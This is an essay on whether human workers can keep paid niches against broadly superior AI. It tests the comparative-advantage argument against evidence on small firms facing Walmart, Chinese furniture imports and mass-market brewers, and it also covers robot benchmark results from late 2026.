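# Whether human workers can keep economic niches against broadly superior AI

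## The comparative-advantage argument and why small firms can test it

The principle of comparative advantage, from trade economics, holds that a producer who is worse than a trading partner at making everything can still gain from trade, and so can the partner, if each concentrates on the goods for which it gives up the least other output. David Ricardo gave the classic statement of the principle, as applied to countries, in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). Some economists now use it to argue that people can keep finding paid work alongside broadly superior AI, meaning AI that does most or all paid tasks better than people do. Critics answer that such work might pay next to nothing.

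Small firms have faced a similar situation. When a dominant entrant (a new competitor with much lower costs or better products) enters a market, some existing firms close, while others keep a niche, a part of the market where they still sell. Records of how many firms keep a niche, how they do it and how much they earn can be used to test the argument about AI, within limits.

### Carrots, bananas and compute

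The newsletter writer Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, explains comparative advantage with an example of two growers. If Betty spends all her time on one crop, she can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas. Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty has an absolute advantage in both crops because she can grow more of either in the same time. But the sensible division of work depends on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a producer gives up. Betty gives up 2 carrots for each banana she grows, and Adam gives up 4. So Betty has a comparative advantage in bananas, because her opportunity cost is lower there, and Adam has one in carrots.

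Now Adam finds a technology that multiplies his output by ten, to 80 carrots or 20 bananas. He can grow eight times as many carrots as Betty and four times as many bananas. But he still gives up 4 carrots for each banana he grows, while she gives up only 2, so Betty should keep growing bananas. Both gain if they trade at any rate between 2 and 4 carrots per banana. At a rate of 3, Betty trades her 5 bananas for 15 carrots, when she could have grown only 10, and Adam gives 15 carrots for bananas he would have given up 20 carrots to grow.

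For AI, Hendrickson restates the comparison in money. Let *w* be the wage and *c* the price of a unit of compute, the computing capacity that AI uses up when it works. Let *L(j)* be a worker's productivity in task *j*, and *A(j)* the productivity of AI in the same task. People should do the task whenever

*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*

The left side is the cost of one unit of output if a person makes it, and the right side is the cost if AI makes it. Rearranged, the rule is that people do the tasks where AI's productivity lead, *A(j)/L(j)*, is smaller than the ratio of the compute price to the wage.

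People can have a comparative advantage in a task and still not be hired to do it. Suppose a unit of compute does as much translation as 100 hours of human labor, and as much home care as 5 hours. An hour of labor costs $20 and a unit of compute costs $60. Compute costs three times as much but does at least five times the work, so an employer would hire nobody. People still have a comparative advantage in home care, but they would get that work only if the wage fell below $12 or the price of compute rose above $100.

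Hendrickson expects that as AI improves, demand for compute will rise and demand for labor will fall, so wages will fall relative to the price of compute until people are the cheaper choice for some tasks. New tasks should appear too, since a richer economy divides work more finely and cheap labor gives firms a reason to find uses for it. Labor economists already think in similar terms. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) reviews a family of models in which firms divide tasks between workers and capital, and comparative advantage governs which replaces which. In Hendrickson's argument, though, people stay in work because their relative wages fall, and Hendrickson grants that comparative advantage is little comfort if pay sinks to the bare minimum for survival.

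### Better at most tasks, or at all of them

People use the argument to defend two different claims. The weak one is that workers will be fine if AI is better at *most* tasks. This claim hardly depends on Ricardo's theory, because workers keep an absolute advantage in the remaining tasks. History offers some support. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, points out that nearly everyone once farmed, many later worked in factories, and most now work in services, and that pay rose a great deal over that time. The median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) adds a condition. It argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them, because very cheap machine output lowers the cost of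 living and can raise the value of the human steps that still limit production.

The strong claim is that people would keep their jobs even if AI were better at *all* tasks. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* argues this by analogy with poor countries, which remain economically valuable even though rich countries can do any given task more efficiently. Smith also accepts that AI may surpass people at everything, but hopes good jobs will remain because limited compute constrains AI and not people.

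The strong case, in which AI does everything better, differs from the weak one by more than a few extra tasks. Smith summarizes a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages can climb steeply as long as a few tasks remain that only people can do, because human labor complements the machines. When machines take over the last of these tasks, human labor becomes a poor substitute for them and wages drop suddenly, though not to zero. If the model is right, the long rise in wages under past automation is weak evidence about wages in the strong case.

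### What the theorem leaves open

Even if AI is better at all tasks and the theorem holds, a person worried about a job would still have four questions.

One is the wage. The economist Roy Ruffin, in *David Ricardo's Discovery of Comparative Advantage*, gives a modern proof that the ratio of the stronger party's pay to the weaker's can fall anywhere between the stronger party's smallest and largest productivity leads. After his discovery, Adam would therefore earn four to eight times as much as Betty, whose income would be equivalent to 10 to 20 carrots. If Adam's output grew another hundredfold, his income would rise from 80 carrots to 8,000, while her range would stay the same.

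The lower limit is what Betty could grow by herself, so it protects her only if she keeps her plot and can live on 10 carrots. Ruffin likewise qualifies the theorem, saying that every country has a place in world markets as long as real income there is enough to survive on. An Econlib essay compares AI to a master weaver who is twice as fast as the apprentice at everything but still leaves the bobbins to the apprentice. The essay concedes that comparative advantage does not determine how the two share the gains, and cites a model by Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the compute needed to replicate a worker's skills.

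The comparative-advantage argument also assumes full employment. Samuelson (2004), in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, states that Ricardian analysis has no long-run unemployment because the wage falls until everyone has a job. If something such as a minimum-wage law, unemployment benefit or the price of food keeps the wage from falling far enough, jobs disappear instead. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, as Smith notes, but their numbers still collapsed once motor vehicles arrived.

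It is also unclear whether the stronger party will bother to trade. The most that Adam can gain from Betty's 5 bananas is 10 carrots, and only if he gives her the fewest carrots she would accept. That is worth some trouble if he has 80 carrots, but if he has 8,000 it is about an eighth of one percent of his output, and the nuisance of dealing with her (haggling, checking the fruit, waiting for it) could easily outweigh the gain. Ruffin's proof, like most textbook versions, sets tariffs and transport costs to zero.

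In this model, the stronger party also has less reason to keep buying as the price improves for the weaker one. If Adam wants more than 5 bananas, he has to grow the rest himself, and the price settles at the 4 carrots he gives up to grow each one. Betty then earns 20 carrots, the most she can get, but Adam saves nothing by buying from her and could stop at no loss.

Finally, the gains may not last. Adam's discovery didn't change who grew what because it multiplied his output of both crops by ten. If it had instead let him grow either 80 carrots or 40 bananas, he would give up 2 carrots for each banana, the same as Betty. Neither could then gain from trade, and Betty would have only what she could grow alone. If he could grow 60 bananas instead of 40, both could gain from trade again, but Betty would have to switch from bananas to carrots.

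Samuelson worked through a case like this for the United States and China. Trade at first raises American real income per head from 0.5 to 1.0 on his index. Then Chinese productivity rises sixteenfold in the good that Americans had been exporting. Relative costs in the two countries become equal, trade stops, and American income returns to 0.5 for as long as the new technology applies. If Chinese productivity rises instead in the good China exports, Americans gain. The United States is the more productive country in this example, but the same arithmetic applies when the less productive country loses its export advantage. A weaker producer's income can therefore depend more on which goods the stronger producer gets better at making than on how fast it improves.

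A reasonable measure of whether workers keep a niche combines the wage, the number of people employed, the stronger party's willingness to trade, and how long the gains last. The theorem of comparative advantage is consistent with jobs that last only a year or don't cover the rent, but workers in such jobs have hardly kept a niche.

### Countries cannot close, and firms can

In Ricardo's example, England needed the labor of 100 men for a year to make a quantity of cloth and 120 to make a quantity of wine. Portugal needed 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal was better at making both but still gained by buying English cloth, because its capital earned more in wine.

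Ricardo then added that English capitalists, and consumers in both countries, would do better still if Portugal made both goods and English capital and labor moved there to make them. He thought people's reluctance to send their capital, or themselves, abroad prevented this. By Ruffin's count, 485 of the 973 words in Ricardo's explanation of the theorem stress this immobility. Within one country, Ricardo saw no such barrier. If profits were higher in Yorkshire than in London, capital would soon move to Yorkshire. An employer who shifts a budget from salaries to compute crosses no border, so the shift is much closer to moving capital from London to Yorkshire than from England to Portugal.

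Countries also differ from firms in that they survive failure. In *Competitiveness*, Paul Krugman (1994) argued against politicians who talked about nations as if they were big companies. A corporation that cannot pay its workers, suppliers and bondholders goes out of business, but a country has "no well-defined bottom line" and goes on existing even if it is unhappy with its economic performance. Countries also buy from each other on a large scale, so one country's success tends to help the others. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals, since Pepsi's workers account for a negligible share of Coca-Cola's sales. General Motors sold practically everything it made to people who did not work there, while the United States exported only about 10 percent of what it produced.

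Workers resemble firms in some ways and countries in others. Like General Motors, they sell nearly all their output to other people, and they have bills to pay every month. But they also buy what their competitor makes and gain when AI makes it cheaper, which is how countries gain from one another. Unlike a firm, a person can't be liquidated, and someone who earns too little may live on savings, relatives or a pension, either temporarily or permanently.

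Regions within a country are a middle case that fits rather well. The regional economist Roberto Camagni argues in *On the Concept of Territorial Competitiveness* (2002) that they compete on absolute advantage, whatever may be true of countries. A weak region has no currency of its own to devalue, and national agreements largely set its wages, so they do not fall far enough to make its products competitive. Its capital and labor then leave. The region can end up "out of business", in Camagni's phrase, or produce nothing and live on commuters' pay, sales of land and houses, and public transfers. Camagni also quotes a paper in which Krugman says that a region whose industries are failing may not attract new ones and can "simply shed people instead".

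Like Camagni's region, workers facing AI contend with mobile capital and sticky wages, but they lack the region's way out because there is no neighboring region where AI is worse. Mobile capital alone does not invalidate the theorem. Ruffin cites later work by Murray Kemp and Ronald Jones which found that Ricardo's basic insight survives even when capital moves freely between countries. The weaker country keeps some role, provided its people can live on the income. Firms face that condition every month and countries hardly ever do, so firms seem the better guide to whether people can keep *paid* niches. Countries are the better comparison for whether people gain as consumers.

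No number of closed shops could refute Ricardo's theorem, because it is algebra. An economist could rightly point out that when a hardware shop closes, its owner and staff find other work, as the theorem describes. But the theorem does not determine the wage, the number employed, the buyer's interest or the duration, and one can look these up for firms.

| Small firm facing a dominant entrant | Worker facing AI |
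|---|---|
| The entrant's price for a similar product | The replacement cost: what it costs to have AI do the person's work |
| The break-even point, where sales just cover rent, stock and pay | The subsistence wage, the lowest on which a worker can live without other income |
| Savings or credit that cover losses for a time | Savings, relatives or benefits |
| Closing | Leaving the occupation, or leaving paid work altogether |

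The match is weakest in the last row. A shopkeeper who closes can usually get a job somewhere, so closing is like leaving an occupation if AI is better at most but not all tasks and other occupations remain. If AI is better at all tasks, the nearest equivalent may be leaving paid work, which is much worse.

Entrants also rarely beat small firms at everything. A discount chain may have lower prices but give worse advice or be farther away. So the record of small firms bears mainly on the weak case, and their failures are better evidence about the strong case than their successes. If most small firms fail against a rival that is better in some respects, workers have little reason to expect to do better against AI that is better in every respect, unless AI faces a capacity limit that the chain did not. If most small firms survive, that is a much less reliable sign that workers would too.

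### Counting the closures

Anyone who uses firms as evidence has to deal with survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted, because surviving firms are easier to find and interview than closed ones. Suppose 100 bookshops face an online seller and 40 are still open ten years later. A researcher visits the 40, learns that 30 of them had specialized, and concludes that specializing saved them. If 45 of the 60 closed shops had specialized too, the share is three quarters in both groups, and there is no evidence that specializing helped.

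Average incomes are misleading in the same way. If five shops earn $20,000 a year and five earn $60,000, the average is $40,000. If the five poorer shops close, the average rises to $60,000, although none of the remaining shops earns more than before. Average pay in an occupation can likewise rise when its worst-paid workers leave. The unemployment rate also omits people who have stopped looking for work.

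Even a steady total can hide losses. A town with 100 cafés before and after a chain arrives may have lost 50 of the original cafés and gained 50 new ones. A sound count has to start with every firm or worker in the market on the day before the entrant came and follow each of them to the end of the study period, including firms that closed in the first year.

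## How closely the small firm's product resembles the entrant's

A cheaper rival mostly hurts firms that sell a close substitute, which is a product buyers readily choose in place of another when it is cheaper. A discount chain that sells toasters takes customers from the toaster shop across the road, but it takes very few from the restaurant next to that shop and may bring it some. Economists use the term "differentiation" for the differences in place, kind, quality or maker that keep buyers from switching to the cheaper seller.

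Walmart's expansion has given economists many chances to study how much differentiation helps small firms. By 1997 the chain had 2,362 discount stores in the United States, many in small towns with shops that already sold the same goods. Small firms that differed from Walmart generally survived better, but some survived for reasons that may not help a worker facing AI, such as their customers' dislike of driving.

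### From a lower price to a closed shop

Suppose a shop sells 4,000 kitchen appliances a year at $100 each. The owner buys each one for $70, so every sale leaves $30 and the year's sales leave $120,000. Rent, staff and the owner's pay come to $100,000. The shop makes $20,000 in profit and would break even at about 3,333 appliances, so it can lose one sale in six before it runs at a loss.

A chain then opens nearby and sells the same appliances for $85. If the owner matches that price, each sale leaves only $15. Even if every customer stays, the owner makes $60,000 a year from sales, against costs of $100,000. So the owner keeps the price at $100 and hopes people will pay it.

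Whether they do depends on how they feel about the shop. Let *p* be the shop's price, *q* the entrant's price, and *d* the extra amount that a particular customer would pay to buy from the shop, perhaps because it is on the way home or because the owner explains things well. The customer leaves when

*p − q > d*

The price gap here is $15. If *d* is below $15 for a tenth of the customers, the shop sells 3,600 appliances and still makes $8,000 a year. If that share is four in ten, it sells 2,400 and loses $28,000. One shop can therefore make a profit while another with the same costs and the same rival loses money, just because their customers differ.

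Despite the loss, the shop does not close at once. If $40,000 of the $100,000 is rent on a lease that the owner can't get out of, closing would save only $60,000 a year. The shop still brings in $72,000, so the owner loses less by staying open until the lease runs out and then closing. Money already spent on shelves and signs does not affect this decision, because it is gone either way. A shop can therefore stay open for years even though its owner would never have opened it knowing what was coming.

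The customers who leave may also be the shop's most valuable. Singh, Hansen and Blattberg studied one supermarket before and after a Walmart opened, as summarized by Ailawadi, Zhang, Krishna and Kruger in the Marketing Science Institute's *MSI Reports* (2008). The supermarket's monthly sales volume fell by 18 percent on average, which would be just enough to put the appliance shop into loss. A fifth of the customers accounted for 70 percent of the lost revenue, and they tended to buy large baskets at weekends.

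### How many discount stores closed

*What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town* (Jia, 2008) gives the best-known estimate of Walmart's effect on close substitutes. It covers 2,065 small and medium-sized US counties between 1988 and 1997, when the share with a Walmart rose from 32 to 48 percent. The small discount stores in the study were general merchandise shops that had fewer than 20 employees and sold roughly what Walmart sold. In 1978, before the chains arrived, the average county had 4.75 of these stores. It had 3.79 in 1988 and 3.46 in 1997.

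Jia's main result is that a chain store makes about half of the discount stores in its market unprofitable. That half includes both stores that close and stores that stay open but earn too little to repay what their owners spent on setting up. With the 1988 estimates, the 2,065 counties in her model would have 9,261 small stores if neither Walmart nor its rival Kmart were present, and 7,173 if Walmart had a store in every county. So about 23 percent would close, or about 18 percent with the 1997 estimates. Another 28 percent (34 percent in 1997) would stay open without recovering their setup costs.

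For someone already in an occupation, the closure rate is the better guide, because they are like a shop owner who has already spent the setup money. Someone deciding whether to spend four years training for that occupation is more like an owner who hasn't yet signed the lease, so the larger number is more relevant to them.

Many small stores survive Walmart's arrival, partly because each closure helps the stores that remain. Small stores in Jia's model compete with one another as well as with Walmart. By her 1988 estimates, if one of four small stores in a county closes, the other three regain about 70 percent of the profit that Walmart's arrival cost them. Workers who stay in a shrinking occupation could get similar relief as others leave, as long as AI doesn't keep taking more of the work.

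A weakness of Jia's closure rates is that they are simulated. She had only counts of stores by county, with no sales, profits or records of individual shops, so she inferred profitability from how many stores each county supported. She did observe a net fall of 693 small discount stores between 1988 and 1997, and she attributes 259 to 380 of these, or 37 to 55 percent, to Walmart's expansion. Other causes therefore explain about half of the decline, even among the shops most like Walmart.

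*Mom-and-Pop Meet Big-Box* (Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Krizan, 2009) tracks individual shops around Washington, D.C., from 1976 to 2005, using Census Bureau records of each store's location and detailed industry. It measures what happened to independent shops and small chains when a big-box store (a very large store, usually part of a national chain) opened or grew within a few miles.

The smaller shops suffered substantially, but only if the big store was both nearby and in the same narrowly defined industry. The harm was greatest within five miles and faded between five and ten. Most of the lost jobs came from shops closing rather than cutting staff. Small restaurant chains gained when a big store in another line of business opened near them. The study covers one fast-growing metropolitan area, which may not resemble a rural county where the nearest alternative to Walmart is 30 miles away.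 Still, it is stronger evidence than Jia's that similarity determines which shops are hurt, because Haltiwanger and colleagues could compare shops in different trades at the same distance from the same big store.

### Why small business as a whole looked unharmed

Sobel and Dean (2008) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. *Supermarket Entry and the Survival of Small Stores* (Borraz, Dubra and colleagues, 2013) reports that the 2008 study found Walmart had no long-run effect on small retailers as a whole, though some sectors grew and others shrank.

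The results are compatible, because Jia looked only at shops that sold what Walmart sold, while Sobel and Dean looked at small firms of every kind. The Marketing Science Institute paper reports figures from an earlier study by Stone, which covered Iowa from 1983 to 1993. In towns where Walmart opened, existing supermarkets lost about 5 percent of their sales, building-material stores lost 13 percent, and other general discount stores lost the most. Home furnishing shops and restaurants, which had little overlap with Walmart, gained 2 to 3 percent.

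Another study that the paper summarizes, by Basker, found that a Walmart opening led to the loss of about three small retail establishments in the county within two years. The counties in Jia's study had an average of 400 to 500 retailers. A loss of three is easy to miss in a total that large, especially if new shops open for other reasons.

Sobel and Dean's result suggests that a local economy can replace the businesses it loses. But a steady number of businesses is weak evidence about whether a given business will survive.

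The result also depends on the small firm selling something the entrant does not. Restaurants near a Walmart gained because Walmart brought shoppers to the area but did not sell restaurant meals. If AI is better at most tasks, workers who do the remaining ones could gain in the same way, but customers would need some other reason to choose human workers if AI is better at every task.

### Grocers that kept selling

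Many people expected Walmart to do to grocers what it had done to discount stores. In 1988 it began opening supercenters, which combine a discount store with a supermarket. *Wal-Mart and the Geography of Grocery Retailing* (Ellickson and Grieco, 2012) tracks the results with a yearly census of US supermarkets from 1994 to 2006. Walmart opened 2,168 supercenters in that time and became the country's largest grocer.

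Only competitors within two miles of a new supercenter had measurable losses. Large chains bore nearly all the losses, mostly because stores already in decline shrank faster. Small grocers lost essentially nothing. New supermarkets kept opening even within that distance, and the number of stores outside the big chains rose by about 700 nationwide.

Ellickson and Grieco give two reasons why groceries differed from discount goods. Food spoils, so people shop for it often and won't drive far each time to save a little. Supermarket chains had also already invested in the computers and distribution networks that gave Walmart its edge over discount stores. The chains were therefore Walmart's nearest equivalents, while small grocers served other customers, including people in poor neighborhoods who had trouble getting to a large store.

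This comparison has some survivorship bias. Chain supermarkets had been expanding since the 1930s, so the small grocers of 1994 had already survived six decades of competition with larger and cheaper stores. Those that the chains could easily replace had presumably closed long before. A count starting in 1930 would probably show a much worse result for small grocers. The small discount stores in Jia's counties, by contrast, were facing the big chains for the first time, just as most workers are facing AI for the first time.

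In *Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models in Continuous Time*, Arcidiacono, Bayer and colleagues (2012) modeled how grocers in urban markets open and close stores. Their result was even more favorable for small grocers, with independents doing better when Walmart arrived while the large chains again lost. One plausible reason is that when a chain store shrinks, some of its former customers do their weekly shop at Walmart and buy the rest at the corner store.

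Supermarkets in Tokyo in the 1990s followed the same pattern. Borraz and colleagues cite a study by Igami, who found that a new large supermarket made existing large and medium-sized ones more likely to close but helped small ones to survive. Igami attributes this to people using big and small stores for different kinds of shopping, which makes floor space a form of differentiation. If so, Japan's law restricting large stores may have protected medium-sized supermarkets more than the small shops it was supposed to help.

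In Montevideo, though, small shops fared worse. The city's authorities were reluctant to approve very large stores, so the supermarket chains opened small branches in residential neighborhoods. Only a third of homes had a car, and people usually walked to the shops. Borraz and colleagues compared 18 districts from 1998 to 2007 and found that when supermarkets added floor space in a district, small food shops there became slightly more likely to close. The effect was clear for groceries, bakeries, butchers and fresh pasta shops.

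In Tokyo, small stores did well because the entrant was large and people used it differently from small stores. In Montevideo, the entrant had adopted a small format. How much a small shop differs from its competitor therefore depends partly on the competitor, and the difference can disappear without any change in the shop.

In the Marketing Science Institute paper, Ailawadi and her co-authors examined whether a firm can make itself more different once a rival has arrived. They compared weekly sales in 46 product categories at 91 stores. Some were near new Walmarts in seven places where the chain opened for the first time between 2000 and 2002, and the others belonged to the same chains as those stores but faced no new Walmart. In general, stores that set themselves apart from Walmart lost less than those that imitated it.

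Supermarkets reduced their losses by selling a larger share of leading national brands and of their own store brands, but also by cutting their regular prices, which is not a form of differentiation. Offering a smaller range of products did not help any type of store. All of the stores belonged to chains, which have far more money to experiment than a family shop has, so the study is better evidence about tactics than about small firms' chances.

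### Furniture makers and Chinese imports

The rise of Chinese manufacturing is a harsher test than Walmart, because it destroyed a large part of the American industries it competed with. In economists' usual theory of factory size, large factories are large because they are more productive, so small ones should close first when imports arrive. Holmes and Stevens argue in *An Alternative Theory of the Plant Size Distribution* (2010) that large and small factories often do different work, even when the Census Bureau puts them in the same industry.

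Wood furniture is their main example. Large factories around High Point, North Carolina, made the standard bedroom and dining sets that furniture stores keep in stock. Small workshops elsewhere, some employing Amish craftsmen, made pieces to order. Chinese factories entered the market for standard pieces. Between 1997 and 2007, the number of wood furniture plants in the High Point region with more than 500 employees fell from 14 to 3.

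Holmes and Stevens estimate that across all industries where Chinese imports surged, the number of plants making standardized goods fell by about two thirds in those ten years. The number of specialty plants changed much less. What remained of these industries shifted toward large cities, where average plant size had always been small.

The researchers had no list of which plants did custom work, so they estimated the split from plants' sizes, locations and shipments. Some plants may also have survived by switching products. The basic finding still looks sound, because High Point's share of the industry fell sharply, whereas the usual theory predicts a slight rise.

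Custom work may have protected these workshops in two ways. Some sell to local customers who come in and design a piece with the maker, and few people will travel far to do that. Others make expensive goods that they can ship anywhere, and depend on talent that is hard to find elsewhere. AI can easily reach local customers, so distance would not protect the first group from it, but talent might still protect the second.

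The number of surviving firms overstates how much work survives. One plant with 500 employees provides as many jobs as 100 workshops with five employees each, so an industry can keep most of its firms and lose most of its jobs. The same may be true of occupations. If AI takes over standard legal drafting and leaves the unusual cases, law firms might keep their niche with a small fraction of their present staff.

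### Local firms with a new rival in town

Being local has protected grocers from a supercenter three miles away and furniture makers from factories in China, but it helps much less against a rival in the same neighborhood. *Does new entry drive out incumbents?* (Ito and Kato, 2016) used data on individual Japanese establishments to estimate how new establishments affect the chance that existing ones close. The effect was largest in nontradable services, which firms have to sell to customers in their own area, and fairly small in manufacturing and in services that firms can sell at a distance.

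Ito and Kato think this is because a local service can't find customers elsewhere. A hairdresser who loses a third of their clients to a newcomer can't replace them with clients in another city, whereas a software firm can look for buyers across the country.

Ito and Kato also found that small establishments were the most likely to close in every sector, which fits badly with Igami's result for Tokyo. The difference is probably partly because Igami studied the effect of large supermarkets, while Ito and Kato included entrants of all sizes. Most new hairdressers, for example, are small, which makes them very close substitutes for small existing ones.

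### Which jobs have the same protection

Suppose AI is better than people at most tasks, including nearly everything done on a screen, but not at physical work. Jobs can then have three kinds of protection similar to those of the surviving firms: the worker is nearby, the work needs a body, or each customer needs something different.

Being nearby loses most of its value when the competitor is AI. An accountant in a small town may keep clients because the next accountant is an hour's drive away. Grocers outside the two-mile zone had the same protection, which depends entirely on travel being inconvenient. Clients don't have to travel to use AI. In Haltiwanger and colleagues' terms, AI is always in the immediate area, so only being in a different line of work could still protect the accountant. Local office workers could end up like the local services in Ito and Kato's data, with all of their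 customers in one place and the new rival there too.

Work that needs a body is better protected, because software cannot unblock a drain or turn a patient over in bed. But few jobs are purely physical, and AI can take over the other parts. An electrician spends years learning to diagnose faulty circuits. If AI can do that from a photograph and then explain the repair, an employer might send someone with three months of training instead. The work would still need a person, but many more people could do it, so the experienced electrician would lose much of what sets them apart.

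The firm evidence is most likely to mislead about custom work. Chinese factories were good at making the same table thousands of times, but changing the design for one buyer in Ohio was expensive and meant consulting the buyer from overseas. AI has no comparable problem, because it can draft a contract for one client's odd circumstances at much the same cost as a standard contract, and it can question the client at any hour. Workers who rely on customization may be more like the shops of Montevideo, whose competitor had adopted their format, than like the Amish workshops.

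Some custom work should last longer, because someone has to find out what the customer needs. A carpenter fitting shelves in an old house has to discover that the wall is crooked. An adviser who has sat in a firm's meetings for ten years knows things that nobody wrote down. These advantages shrink as people give AI more cameras, recordings and files to work with.

The price gap is another reason for caution. Jia reports average markups of 27.9 percent at regular department stores and 20.9 percent at discount stores in the 1990s. For goods bought at the same cost, those markups would make the discount store less than 10 percent cheaper. The real gap was wider because chains also bought their goods more cheaply, but a mild preference for the old shop was still enough to keep a customer.

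Suppose a translator charges $200 for a document that AI can translate for $1. The gap *p − q* in the formula *p − q > d* is then $199, so the client stays only if having this translator is worth at least $199 more to them than using AI. A client who would pay only 20 percent extra to keep a translator they know will leave. Cutting the fee to $100 doesn't change much, because the client must still value the translator at $99 more than AI.

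Small shops often gave better advice than Walmart, which raised *d*. But if AI translates better than a human, *d* may be negative for clients who care only about the text, and they would switch even if the prices were equal. That leaves human translators with clients who care who does the work and clients who need something AI cannot do at all.

### What robots could do in November 2026

If robots learn to do physical work well and cheaply, the second kind of protection disappears too, and AI that is better at most tasks becomes better at nearly all of them. Several tests from November 2026 indicate roughly how far off this is.

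On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the company's models moved metal brackets from bins into containers in the order the production line needed them. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reported that the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, but that the company had not disclosed the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket, one in 25 goes wrong, and a person would have to catch the error.

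The same model was less reliable at other tasks. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the model succeeded 93 percent of the time at closing a toolbox lid, 75 percent at taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The model's predecessor scored 0, 29 and 0 percent on these tasks.

General-purpose language models can also control robots, though their makers did not build them mainly for that. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models operated a simulated humanoid in ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice attempts at a task and then ten scored ones, each in a new room with a different layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 61 successes in 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 43.

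GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, playing a melody on a toy piano and adding numbers on an abacus. But all the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. That performance poses little threat to people who clean houses for a living. Still, the best model did several tasks perfectly even though the rooms changed, so a varied workplace by itself gives workers little protection.

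For physical workers, the speed at which robots are improving is more worrying than their current ability. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-testing company Playground, combines results from many benchmarks. It reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over one year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Real robots show a similar jump. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent of attempts at 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

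Robots also have to be cheap enough. Playground projects that, if progress since September continues, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark for real robots within a year. Each task would take minutes and cost about $12. A person paid $24 an hour who needs five minutes for such a task costs $2. By Hendrickson's rule, which compares the cost of a unit of output from a person and from AI, the person would keep the job even though the robot could do it.

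That margin could last for years or disappear quickly. The robot's cost would have to fall by five sixths to match the person's, and computing costs have often fallen by more than that. In the meantime, robots, like Chinese furniture, will probably take over standardized work first, such as sorting parts on a production line, and only later repairs in old buildings, where every job is different. An experienced plumber can reasonably expect to keep working for a while. A teenager considering a plumbing apprenticeship, like someone about to open a discount store in 1978, has to judge whether the income will last long enough to cover the cost of entry.

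## Buyers who care who did the work

Some buyers pay more for a product because of who made it, even when a cheaper one works just as well. This could be the most durable way for workers to differentiate themselves from AI, because a preference for human work could last even if AI became better at every task. A novel written by AI would still lack a human author, however good it was.

For decades, small brewers, booksellers and watchmakers have relied partly on customers who care who makes or sells what they buy. The number of these businesses gives some idea of how many workers such customers could support.

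### Room at the edges of a mass market

In 1983 the United States had only 43 brewing firms. The management scholar Michael Porter had cited brewing as a typical industry that newcomers could hardly enter, because large breweries had such a cost advantage. By mid-2000 there were more than 1,400 breweries. The sociologists Glenn Carroll and Anand Swaminathan explained the reversal with a theory called resource partitioning, in which small specialist firms find it easier to survive once a few large firms dominate the mass market (George 2002).

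Suppose a scale of bitterness runs from 0 to 100, with most drinkers near the middle. Five national brewers sell beers at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and each can win drinkers up to 10 points away, so together they cover everyone from 30 to 70. They compete hardest for the middle, where sales are largest and brewing is cheapest, and four of them fail. The survivor, at 50, covers only 40 to 60. Making a second and third beer for the remaining drinkers would cost it more than those drinkers would bring in. A small brewer can now survive by selling to drinkers at 65, though it would have had little chance when all five national brewers were competing.

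The theory makes testable predictions, which AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?* summarizes from Carroll and Swaminathan's study of American brewing. As the market becomes more concentrated, more specialists should start up and fewer should close. But firms that compete on scale, including small brewers that make the same beer as their large rivals, should be more likely to close the smaller they are by comparison.

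Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan (2002) list four reasons why customers at the edges of a market might stay with specialists: location, customization, a dislike of mass production, and status. AI weakens the first two because it can reach any client and tailor its work cheaply. It also undermines the theory's claim that the large surviving firm leaves the edges alone to save money. An AI that writes thrillers for millions of readers can write a novel for twelve of them at little extra cost. The remaining two reasons, status and a dislike of mass production, both depend on who the maker is.

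Beer provides some evidence that these two can be enough. When the big breweries noticed the specialist market growing, they released their own specialty beers. George reports that some were as good as the small brewers' and sometimes more consistent, yet small firms kept multiplying. Many of their customers saw them as underdogs who cared about more than profit, and knowing an obscure beer gave a drinker some status, much as knowing wine does.

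But the preference is far from universal. Carroll and Swaminathan found that people in Hong Kong associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene, and did not romanticize it. Patients could come to think of human doctors the same way.

### American craft beer

The United States had over 4,000 brewers in the 1870s, according to *The US Brewing Industry from Farm to Pint* (Berning and McCullough, 2017). In *Regional Economics in the Craft Beer Sector*, Peake counts almost 1,000 breweries just after Prohibition and fewer than 100 in 1970. The recovery was slow. In *Craft Beer in the United States*, Elzinga, Tremblay and Tremblay (2015) count 2 craft brewers in 1979, 1,625 in 1998 and 2,347 in 2012. Craft brewers' share of the beer market first passed 1 percent in 1994 and reached 6.4 percent in 2012.

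While craft brewers multiplied, the number of mass-market brewers fell from 42 to 19. Most of the new firms belonged to newcomers to the industry, many of whom had started by brewing at home. This is discouraging for workers, because a niche for human translators in 2050 would do little for a translator who loses her clients in 2027.

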